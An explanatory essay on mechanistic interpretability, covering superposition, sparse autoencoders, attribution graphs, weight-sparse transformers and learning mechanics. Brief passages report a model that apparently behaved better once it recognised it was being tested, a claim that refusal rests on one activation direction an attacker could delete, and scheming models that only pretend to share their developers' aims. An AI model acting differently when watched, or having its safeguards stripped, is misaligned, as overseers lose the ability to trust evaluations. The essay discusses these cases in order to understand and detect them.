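# Enumerating Mechanisms versus Discovering General Principles in Neural Network Interpretability

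## What interpretability tries to explain, and two ways of going about it

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers start with random weights and run gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples, so nobody chooses the final values by hand. The trained network can classify photographs or hold a conversation, but the procedure doesn't give engineers an explanation of how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for that explanation inside the network, in its parts and their effects on one another.

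Researchers disagree about what interpretability should produce. Some want a full inventory of the parts of particular models, while others want laws that hold for many models, including ones that don't exist yet. In 2024 and 2025, several groups began to judge their work by whether it solves a chosen safety problem, even if they understand little of the model. Most of the terms in this debate come from work on image classifiers, where they are also easiest to learn.

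### Weights, features and circuits

A network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. In the plainest design each neuron takes the numbers that the layer before it puts out, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up, and passes the total on if it is positive:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the outputs of earlier neurons, the w's are weights, and b is a constant that training also sets. The result, a, is the neuron's activation, which changes with the input even though the weights stay fixed after training.

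Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient of a network. They attribute the difficulty of understanding it to its complexity, not to hidden information. Reading millions of these numbers still doesn't explain why the network labelled a photograph "car". Reverse engineering means working back from the numbers to a description of the computation that a person can follow, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

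The units of such a description are features. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, which gave the field much of its vocabulary, define a feature as a scalar function of the input, so each image shown to the network yields one number. In their networks, a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons or, in the simplest case, a single neuron. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain with some justification that people use the word for both the component inside the network and the property of the input that it tracks. Both a curve detector and a curve are therefore called features. Context usually makes the meaning clear, but "how many features does this model have?" is a different question in each sense.

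A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues found a small one in InceptionV1, an image classifier. A neuron in one of its later-middle layers responds to cars, using features from earlier layers that include wheels and car windows. Weights in this type of network also depend on position, so they show where in the image each part has to be. Windows count towards "car" at the top of the patch of image that the neuron covers, and wheels count at the bottom, so a wheel above a window does little to activate the neuron. Anyone who understands these features can check this explanation against the weights.

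The same group tested such readings mostly on curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. When they generated images to activate these neurons as strongly as possible, the images showed curves. When they rotated real images, activity passed from one detector to its neighbour in orientation. They also set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following their own account of how the original worked, and it mimicked the learned detectors to a significant degree. But they conceded that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights, and that some rare other stimulus might also activate the neurons. These gaps hardly matter for a claim about curves, but resolving them would be most of the work of giving a complete account of the network.

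A worse obstacle is that in the layer after InceptionV1's car neuron, no single neuron detects only cars. The network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them in the same activations.

Simple geometry shows why that can work. The joint state of two units, whose values may be positive or negative, is a point on a plane. Three features can each have a direction on that plane, 120 degrees apart. Projecting the point onto a feature's direction and replacing any negative result with zero gives that feature's reading. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1, while the other two projections are cos 120° = −½, which become zero. Two units can therefore represent three features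 without error when only one is present. But if two are present at once, each at strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1. So this works best when the features rarely occur together, as with cars and dogs in the training photographs. In a layer of n neurons, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a large network can represent many more features than it has neurons.

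Superposition makes a network hard to interpret because its neurons become polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several different things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for twenty-five possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time. Much later work addresses this problem, including the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network meant to separate the overlapping features.

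### The programme of "Zoom In"

Olah and colleagues drew three claims from these observations, which they acknowledged were speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and can be rigorously studied and understood. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be studied and understood. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They took the format from Theodor Schwann's 1839 statement of cell theory, which also made three claims. Two of those survive in modern biology, but the third, on how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues still thought a strong version of their own idea was worth stating.

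"Zoom In" supports its claims about features and circuits with worked examples, but acknowledges that its evidence for universality is anecdotal. Curve detectors and detectors for the boundary between fine and coarse texture appeared in four image classifiers of different design: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network.

Some researchers wanted to judge interpretability methods by benchmarks, and others by whether users found the explanations helpful. Olah and colleagues proposed the standard of natural science, under which researchers study a network as a biologist studies an organism and make claims about it that could turn out false. Claims about circuits meet this standard, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. But a true statement about the car circuit covers only a tiny part of what InceptionV1 does. Olah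 and colleagues hoped, but had not shown, that with enough effort researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the same series, argues that if every neuron had a meaning and the connections formed meaningful circuits, this would open the way to reverse engineering networks completely.

The essay proposes spending thousands of hours tracing neurons and their connections, but it also describes abstract patterns that recur across different circuits. Olah and colleagues called these patterns motifs, a term borrowed from systems biology. In InceptionV1, for instance, separate pathways detect dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and then both feed neurons that respond to a head facing either way. This layout isn't specific to dogs, and understanding it once makes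 it easier to understand every other circuit in which it occurs. Olah and colleagues wrote that in the long run the study of motifs "may be more important than the study of individual circuits".

However, they wanted to understand the circuits first, as a foundation. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, kept that order and compared it to programming: it is good to be able to reduce any program to machine instructions, but programmers don't work at that level. He also distinguished motifs, which repeat within one network, from universality, which is repetition across networks. So the programme included both cataloguing and generalising from the start. Simon and colleagues instead begin with the mathematics of training and would like to derive from it the conditions under which such features and circuits form at all.

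### One model, or models in general

The cognitive scientist Sean Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows an old distinction from personality psychology that separates the two strategies. Idiographic research characterises an individual case, while nomothetic research draws conclusions about a population, usually from a sample because nobody can observe the whole.

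For neural networks, the individual case is what Trott calls a model instance, a system with an architecture A, initial weights θ and training data D. Let P be a property, such as containing a circuit that does a certain job. An idiographic finding is that P holds for one combination of A, θ and D, while a nomothetic finding is that P holds for every combination within a stated range, including those that nobody has trained. The range can be modest, and Trott's own experiment covered only a few sizes and random starting points of one family of language models.

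The two kinds of finding also take different forms. Language models contain attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another, and a typical result about a single model is a list of specific heads, such as head 1 in layer 3 and head 2 in layer 4. That list may be enough for mapping the model, but it is useless as a general claim, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and the same function may well end up in a different head if the model is trained again. To generalise, a researcher first has to define what makes circuits in two models the same.

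If enumeration succeeded completely, it would describe a model M's features, the directions that represent them, and the circuits that connect them in enough detail to trace any output of M back to its causes and predict the effect of any edit. That description alone would not justify any conclusion about M's successor.

The search for general principles would hand over statements about models before anyone trains them. A few modest ones exist. Simon and colleagues describe a rule for scaling a network's settings with its width under which the best learning rate (the size of each training step) stays nearly constant, so that engineers can tune a narrow, cheap network and carry the value over to a wide one. They add that the theory behind the rule concerns very wide networks and does not fully explain why it works so well at practical sizes. Someone who possessed a whole body of such laws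 might still have no idea what a given neuron in M responds to. What they should notice is that new models surprise them less, in the everyday sense that fewer things happen which they had no reason to expect. (Information theory also has a measure of surprise, in bits.)

How much these two goals differ depends on universality, the claim that different networks learn similar features and circuits. Olah and colleagues write that if the claim holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features", and a catalogue of one model would serve for the rest. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Trott calls the field "arguably" nomothetic, or concerned with general laws, because its founders made universal circuits a goal. He grants that the question of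 generalising does not arise for purely idiographic work, which studies individual cases for their own sake. His description of the field's ambition seems right, but most of its findings concern one model or a few, and Trott himself argues that the field has no settled principles for deciding which other models they apply to.

### Ambitious and pragmatic work

The distinction between ambitious and pragmatic interpretability is separate from this one, though people often conflate the two. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, writes in the personal statement *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the goal of ambitious interpretability is to fully understand how neural networks work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had turned away from that goal. The team now picks a concrete safety problem,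 tries the simplest method first and measures progress on a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for the real aim. Simon and colleagues, in a footnote, describe the split as one between people who want a full explanatory theory and people who want targeted interventions in particular cases. This description equates ambitious work with general work and pragmatic work with particular work, but the research doesn't divide that way.

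Gao's examples of ambitious interpretability fall on both sides. One is a circuit that researchers published in 2022 for indirect object identification, the task of finishing a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to" with the right name. The account covers one model, involves over two dozen attention heads, and leaves out whole classes of component. Gao also includes singular learning theory, a mathematical framework that goes back to Sumio Watanabe. It is a framework for explaining learning through the geometry of the loss landscape, the surface that gives a network's error for every possible setting of its weights. Gao hopes it will explain how models generalise, without listing any model's parts.

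Anthropic's pre-release testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example of pragmatic work on a single model. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction, misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of roughly 8%. Google DeepMind notes that they did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals.

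The remaining combination, pragmatic and general, has the least work behind it, and nobody seems to have claimed it under that name. One plausible example is the claim, which Google DeepMind cites as testable, that a language model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in its activations. If so, deleting that direction should make the model comply. Applied to chat models in general, this is a regularity that anyone can test on a model they have never examined. It also bears directly on how easily an attacker could remove a safeguard.

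Even the Sonnet case is meant to inform work on other models. Google DeepMind values it because the eventual aim is to suppress test-awareness in much more capable future models, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best stand-ins available. Even a team that gives up on understanding the whole of any model therefore needs some reason to think that what worked on this one model will work on the next.

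## The case for enumerating features and circuits

People who want a full inventory of a model's parts usually begin with the smallest ones, although the questions they worry about, such as whether a model lies, concern the whole model. Olah admits that this is a strange decision, but defends it by saying that, in his experience, people who start with a plausible hypothesis about a neural network and look for support are easily misled.

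In his example, a researcher suspects that one layer of an image classifier contains a dog-head detector. A common way to check is to fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the layer's activations that predicts whether a picture contains a dog's head. Suppose the layer has detectors only for snouts, fur and eyes, and the dog-head detector is one layer later. The probe can combine those signals to predict dog heads very accurately, so the researcher reports a dog-head detector in a layer that has none. A large network computes many things that correlate with any sensible guess, so a search like this often succeeds even when the guess is wrong.

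This is why Olah wants circuits to come first, as a foundation: researchers could then check any claim about larger abstractions against the weights.

Olah wants a complete set of features for safety reasons. He would like to be able to claim that a model will never lie, or never manipulate people. Ordinary testing measures a model's average behavior on the inputs somebody tried, but a claim about "never" also covers the inputs nobody tried. Researchers could go through a complete list of features and so have some way to account for everything the model might do. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative. The list would have to be complete because a partial one might show that a model has a feature for deception but could never show that it has none.

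In practice, researchers split a model into parts, describe what each part does, and then change a part to check whether the effect matches the description. They disagree most about the first step.

### Splitting activations with a sparse autoencoder

Most of today's language models are transformers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called residual channels, that each layer reads from and adds to. Layers of attention heads alternate with layers of ordinary neurons, called MLPs.

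Because of superposition, few of these neurons have a single meaning. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to recover the overlapping features. Let x be the model's activations at one point on one token, perhaps a few thousand numbers. The SAE has a dictionary of m directions, d₁ to dₘ, where m is usually much larger than the length of x. For each direction it computes a strength fᵢ(x), which is zero or positive, using one ordinary neuron per direction. From these strengths it rebuilds the activations:

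x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here x̂ is the SAE's approximation of x, and b is a constant list of numbers that training sets along with the dictionary. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over a very large number of tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. A larger λ leaves fewer entries active on each token but makes the reconstruction worse. Engineers also hold every dᵢ at length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by stretching the directions and shrinking the strengths, without reducing the number of active entries.

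The earlier example of three features in two units, 120 degrees apart on a plane, shows why the penalty helps. A dictionary of those three directions exactly rebuilds any one feature at strength 1 with a single entry, so the strengths sum to 1. A dictionary of the two axes and their opposites can also rebuild everything exactly, but it needs two entries for the second feature, which lies at (−0.5, 0.87), and their strengths sum to 1.37. The penalty therefore favours the first dictionary, which matches the features. Researchers hope the same happens in a real model, where nobody knows the features beforehand. But the formula doesn't measure meaning, and other dictionaries might do equally well.

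*The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how the company carried out all three steps on a commercial model. Its researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for literal or figurative hedging or hesitation and one for genres of music that express discontent. They used another AI system to help interpret the features. When they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them. SAEs have since performed worse than hoped on several practical tasks, which helped turn some researchers towards pragmatic work.

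The learned dictionary may also be less necessary than the field assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that a language model's MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as an SAE's, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly. If this holds widely, researchers can trace circuits without the approximation that an SAE introduces.

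### Attribution graphs and parameter decomposition

A list of features doesn't show how the features connect. Gao distinguishes two easily confused properties in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity, which SAEs are designed to produce, means that each feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most others. An SAE can achieve the first without the second, leaving researchers with millions of clean features but too many connections between them to make sense of.

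Anthropic's attribution graphs describe a model's computation one prompt at a time. Researchers first train transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so that their features can stand in for the layer's computation. In the cross-layer version, a feature in one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. The researchers then run the model on a single prompt and hold the resulting attention patterns fixed. This makes each feature's direct effect on a later one a product: if feature s has activation aₛ and a fixed weight w links it to feature t, the effect is aₛw. The graph shows the features that matter on this prompt, with these products as its edges. Amodei describes an example in which someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

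The intermediate "Texas" step makes that explanation interesting, but the method can get such steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a test on a toy model whose true circuit the experimenters knew. The transcoder could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single-step connections, which reproduced the model's behaviour but misrepresented how the model computed it. In the Dallas example, such an error would produce a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" and omit the "Texas" step. The experiment shows that this error can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it happens in commercial models.

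Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead of the activations. It writes a model's weights W as a sum of components:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ

The components are trained to add up to the original weights, with only a few mattering on any one input, so that removing the rest leaves the output nearly unchanged. A component P₁ is part of the model's weights and is present on every input, so a good description of it would cover all inputs, whereas an attribution graph describes the computation on one prompt. But the components come from a second round of training. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, point out that this raises the question of whether a decomposition reflects the model's computation or its own training objective. The same question applies to SAEs and transcoders.

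### Training a model that is easier to take apart

One way to avoid the question is to train a model that needs no decomposition. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code in the usual way, except that after every training step they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They began by allowing all weights to be nonzero and typically lowered the number allowed over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one in a thousand weights were nonzero. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels, so training has little room to spread a concept across many neurons.

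To test whether this made the models easier to interpret, the team wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable is a set or a string. For each task, the team searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, using an algorithm that removed as many units as possible while keeping the task loss below a set level. This was usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The units are single neurons, single channels of an attention head, and single reads from or writes to a residual channel, joined by individual weights.

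The researchers removed units by mean ablation, which freezes a unit's activation at its average over the whole training set so that it carries no information about the current input. The model could still do the task when they ablated everything outside the circuit, so the circuit was sufficient. It was also necessary, because performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuit.

The circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models of equal general ability. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type to the end of the string.

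A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Anyone who knows this can work out how to make the circuit fail. Two open brackets among 20 tokens average to 0.1, but among 200 tokens only 0.01, so a long nested list should fall below the threshold and get one bracket too few. Gao and colleagues found this failure in the whole model as well as in the pruned circuit. They also made the model add an extra bracket by putting an unmatched one in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too, which is some evidence that the sparse model's method of counting isn't unique to it.

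These are the best cases, because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a researcher-day interpreting each by hand. Even so, the explanations leave out other connections that the circuits' parts have. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and other attention channels and neurons that the simplified account omits have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues thought that someone might find the string circuit without having the task in mind, but that the bracket circuit would be difficult to find that way. This matters for enumeration because nobody can list in advance every task that a language model performs.

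For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser improves interpretability but worsens the model's predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. The team concludes that building frontier models this way will be infeasible. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists the size limit and the extra computation as problems.

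The team hopes instead to eventually train one moderate-sized model, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and interpret all of it, according to its forum summary of the work. In a comment on Gao's post announcing the result, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues give a partial answer in the paper, where they expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large and think AI systems may have to help make sense of them. They also accept that capable models may do complex things in ways that cannot be described simply, which would limit the ambitious programme.

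### How far the field has come since 2022

Gao measures the progress against the circuit for indirect object identification, which Kevin Wang and colleagues found in the small version of GPT-2 in 2022. In the sentence about Mary, John and the keys, one group of heads detects that "John" has occurred twice. At the end of the sentence, a second group uses this to steer attention away from "John", and a third copies the remaining name, "Mary". Heads that push against the right answer complicate this account, as do backup heads that take over the copying when a researcher removes the heads that normally do it.

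The circuit has over two dozen heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares it with the sparse circuits, which explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao adds that his team's test was slightly stricter. His team replaced the removed parts with their average over all the training data, whereas the earlier researchers used the average over similar sentences, which can preserve information those sentences share.

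The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. Wang and colleagues kept or discarded whole heads, so the 1,500 channels include any unused ones inside a useful head. The 16-fold difference better measures what sparse training achieves, because it comes from applying the same pruning procedure to sparse and dense models. Gao raises the larger caveat in a footnote. His team built new models that are easier to interpret, while the 2022 circuit explains a model that already existed. He doesn't think this completely invalidates the comparison, since he guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

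The evidence for that guess is preliminary. His team trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string, edited the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type, and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second edit, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Each edit acted on only one hand-picked channel, so these results are far from explaining the dense model.

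### Whether the small circuits describe the model

In 2026 two follow-ups tested the sparse models more closely. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained his own sparse models on short stories and mostly reproduced the main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task, in which the correct continuation was "when" after a sentence beginning "when rita went to the woods" and "is" after the same sentence with a man's name. There was no reason for the model to contain a circuit for this task, but the algorithm still found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he" as the correct continuations, took about 10 units.

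Another of Drori's tests used a simplified form of the indirect-object task, with sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender, and the full model got 81% of those sentences right. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required accuracy. Many of those 77 produced circuits that used only the second method. These circuits were small and readable and did the task they were pruned for, but they could not explain how the model handled same-gender sentences.

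Drori mostly removed units by setting them to zero, because that gave smaller circuits than Gao's team's method of replacing them with their averages. In hindsight, he thinks averages might have been more faithful, though with circuits of about 100 units for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. So his results don't refute the circuits that Gao's team published. He blames the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

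A researcher who works on parameter decomposition explained in reply how such circuits can arise. Suppose two units outside the circuit add 3 and −3 to an answer's score, so that they cancel. An algorithm that can remove any units may delete only the −3 and raise the answer's score, although the original model never did this. The remedy is to use a second, adversarial algorithm that removes whichever units outside the proposed circuit would do the most damage. If the circuit really is sufficient, no choice of removals should hurt its performance much. The adversarial algorithm needs some restrictions, since otherwise it can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

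Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked how many individual weights have a description that holds across all of a model's training text, rather than just on a particular task. Their procedure sets one weight to zero, finds where the model's predictions change most, and has a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. It then tests the rule on new text. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least three quarters of what the model lost, and restoring it only everywhere else recovers at most a quarter.

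On their strictest count, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model passed, and 9.6% in Drori's, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model of the same design and 0.4% in an ordinary pretrained model. Sparse training therefore makes a real difference even when nobody chooses a convenient task. But a rule for when a weight matters doesn't fully explain what the weight does, and at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model lacked even such a rule. Gao similarly concedes in his post that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits his team isolated.

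### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao gives two reasons to pursue full understanding, even though results so far are partial and less ambitious methods are useful now. The first compares interpretability to debugging software. A programmer who inserts commands to print a few values learns a little from each run, while one who uses a debugger to see the program's internal state can find out all at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks tests of a model's behaviour are like the printed values. They are least useful when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that a model shares its developers' aims or that it is scheming, which means only pretending to share them.

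His second reason is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones. Developers who don't know why a safety technique works can't tell when it will stop working, whereas those who do know may have some warning. In the bracket circuit, for example, someone who had only seen the model close short lists correctly would have no reason to expect it to fail on long ones, but someone who knew about the averaging step could predict the failure.

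Gao also answers the complaint that "full understanding" is too vague a goal. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with the ones its written explanation predicts and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also test circuits with causal scrubbing, a strict method that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics anyone can devise, so researchers use weaker metrics and tighten them as the techniques improve. He sees this as good news because it leaves so much progress to measure. But Drori, whose circuits scored well on size and accuracy, warns that optimising those two numbers alone will probably produce appealing but misleading explanations. Gao expects researchers to discover flaws in their metrics and replace them,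 but his argument depends on their finding the flaws as quickly as they learn to exploit them.

In the most serious reply to Gao's post, a commenter asked what full understanding would mean. The commenter thinks it is unattainable if it means that one person can answer any question about a model without handing it to another system, because a capable model absorbs more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in their head.

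Even if the person could look up only the parts that bear on a given question, they would need the rest of the detail to be certain of the answer, because they would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. The commenter used to be more hopeful about settling for good evidence without certainty, but points to models that repair themselves when researchers remove a part, and to heads that work against the answer. Both appear in the 2022 circuit. The commenter also doesn't see why work with such a modest goal should still count as ambitious, but likes most of the research that Gao describes and thinks much of it is more likely than other work to carry over to very different future systems.

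One reply from defenders of enumeration is that nobody needs to remember features one by one if they come in families. Olah compares a model to a large database, which people can understand through its structure, however many entries it contains. Some language models appear to have neurons for a particular token in a particular language. If there were 1,000 such tokens and 20 languages, a single rule would describe 20,000 features. Such a rule leaves less to remember, but even if it fits every feature examined so far, it may have exceptions. Olah concedes that superposition has made such structure much harder to find in language models than in image classifiers.

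Another answer is to let AI systems do the work. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that general-purpose agents such as Claude Code can already search for a given circuit in a given model on request. This approach abandons the commenter's first definition, which ruled out delegation. Olah would accept automation if he had to, but he prefers an analysis that people can follow. If one AI system audits another, people must decide whether to trust the auditor, which may fail when other safety methods do. Olah sees a possible middle way in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts.

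Researchers can also search for hidden structure. By letting an opponent choose which parts to remove, they directly try to find whatever would overturn an explanation, including backup heads and parts that cancel each other. This method covers only the inputs tested, so it cannot provide the certainty that the commenter's second step requires.

How serious the objection is depends on what people want to claim. It is close to decisive against Olah's hope of showing that a model will never lie, because one overlooked mechanism would be enough to make that claim false. It is weaker against Gao's debugger. Programmers fix large systems without keeping the whole program in mind, because a debugger shows them the values that are actually in memory. But Drori's pruned circuits sometimes showed a computation that the model wasn't performing, and a debugger that did that would be worse than printing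 values.

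## The case for general principles

Even an accurate analysis of one network's mechanisms explains only that network. Supporters of general principles want results that carry over to other networks, and some also complain that cataloguing mechanisms leaves researchers with more to understand than they had at the start.

*Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay that compares circuit work to biology and argues for adding a physicist's approach, makes this complaint. A language model already has billions of weights. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders add millions of features that somebody has to describe, and these can combine into an astronomical number of circuits. Nobody could list the molecules in a litre of air, but thermodynamics lets physicists predict a lot about the air from a few quantities such as pressure and temperature. The hope is to find something comparable to the second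 law of thermodynamics for language models.

The comparison is a little unfair to researchers who catalogue features. If superposition works as they think, the millions of features were already in the model, and the extra networks only separate them. Also, temperature is useful because the molecules of a gas are much alike, whereas a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is nothing like a feature for quotation marks. The argument for general principles therefore depends on whether neural networks have aggregate quantities that obey simple laws.

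### What learning mechanics asks for

Simon and thirteen colleagues argued in April 2026 that networks do have such quantities. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". It would study how gradients move a network's weights during training, much as mechanics studies how forces move objects through space.

Simon and colleagues want this theory to start from the things an engineer chooses (the architecture, data, loss and learning rule) and to make numerical predictions that a simple experiment could refute. The predictions would mostly concern totals and averages, such as the error over a whole test set. They don't want a theory that describes everything, which they compare to a map as large as the world. Their theory would deliberately omit details that a complete catalogue would have to include.

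They also want the theory's limits stated explicitly, and they expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks. This complicates cooperation with circuit researchers, whose most complete explanations are of small networks.

Their evidence comes from five areas: networks with exact solutions, limits in which large networks become simpler, empirical laws, rules for choosing training settings, and behaviour that many different systems share.

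### A network with an exact solution

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without the step that replaces negative values with zero. Each layer only multiplies and adds, so a single layer could compute anything the whole network does. Training it is still complicated, because the weights of different layers multiply one another.

Take two uncorrelated inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has to learn the outputs y₁ = 4x₁ and y₂ = x₂. It has two hidden units, one on the path from x₁ to y₁ and one on the path from x₂ to y₂. The weights that would cross between the paths start at zero, and training leaves them there. Each path has an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, so its strength is u = ab, and training should bring u to the target strength s, which is 4 for one path and 1 for the other. Half the average squared error on a path is

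½(s − ab)²

Gradient descent with very small steps moves each weight downhill on this error:

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

From these equations, a² − b² has a rate of change of 2ab(s − ab) − 2ab(s − ab) = 0. Weights that start equal therefore stay equal, and the strength u then obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the equation for logistic growth, in which a quantity grows in proportion to its own size until it nears a ceiling. If the path starts with strength u₀, the solution is

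u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

and the path is halfway to its target at time t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s.

Suppose both paths start at 0.001. The path with target 4 reaches half its target at t = 1.04, when the path with target 1 has reached less than 1% of its own. The path with target 1 doesn't reach half its target until t = 3.45. In a network with only one layer of weights, starting from zero, the equation is dw/dt = s − w, so both paths would be halfway at t = 0.69. The order of learning therefore comes from having two layers and a small starting point, because each path's growth depends on the strength it already has.

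In a larger task, a "path" becomes an input pattern paired with an output pattern, and s measures how strongly the two correlate. (These are the singular vectors and singular values of the correlation matrix.) Saxe and colleagues solved this case in 2014. Their solution requires uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that line up with the task, as in the example. No language model meets those conditions, but Simon and colleagues point to many experiments in which nonlinear networks also learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

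The constant a² − b² exists because doubling a and halving b leaves the network's output unchanged. Theorists later showed that other symmetries of this kind also produce constants. Attention layers have such a symmetry, so a result from a toy network yields a prediction about transformers. In real training, these quantities change slightly, in ways that theorists can also predict.

### Limits, laws and training settings

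Physicists derive the ideal gas law by assuming infinitely many particles, and it still describes the gas in a real balloon. Deep learning theorists also study networks with infinitely many neurons per layer. They found that these networks can learn in two very different ways, depending on how the network's output is scaled.

In one experiment, a network of ordinary size, with 200 neurons, learns to imitate a network of three neurons, and the experimenter multiplies the larger network's output by a constant. With a constant of 0.1, the weights grow a lot and cluster around the directions of the three neurons. With a constant of 30, a tiny change in the weights has a large effect on the output, so the error falls while the weights barely move. Theorists call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy. A lazy network's hidden layers stay close to their random starting values, so a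 researcher would find almost no learned features there. This is one of the more useful results in the collection for interpretability because it concerns whether a network has learned features to catalogue.

Many theorists also believe that practical networks are rough approximations of infinite ones, much as a weather model's grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit from finite size that engineers could not get any other way would refute this view.

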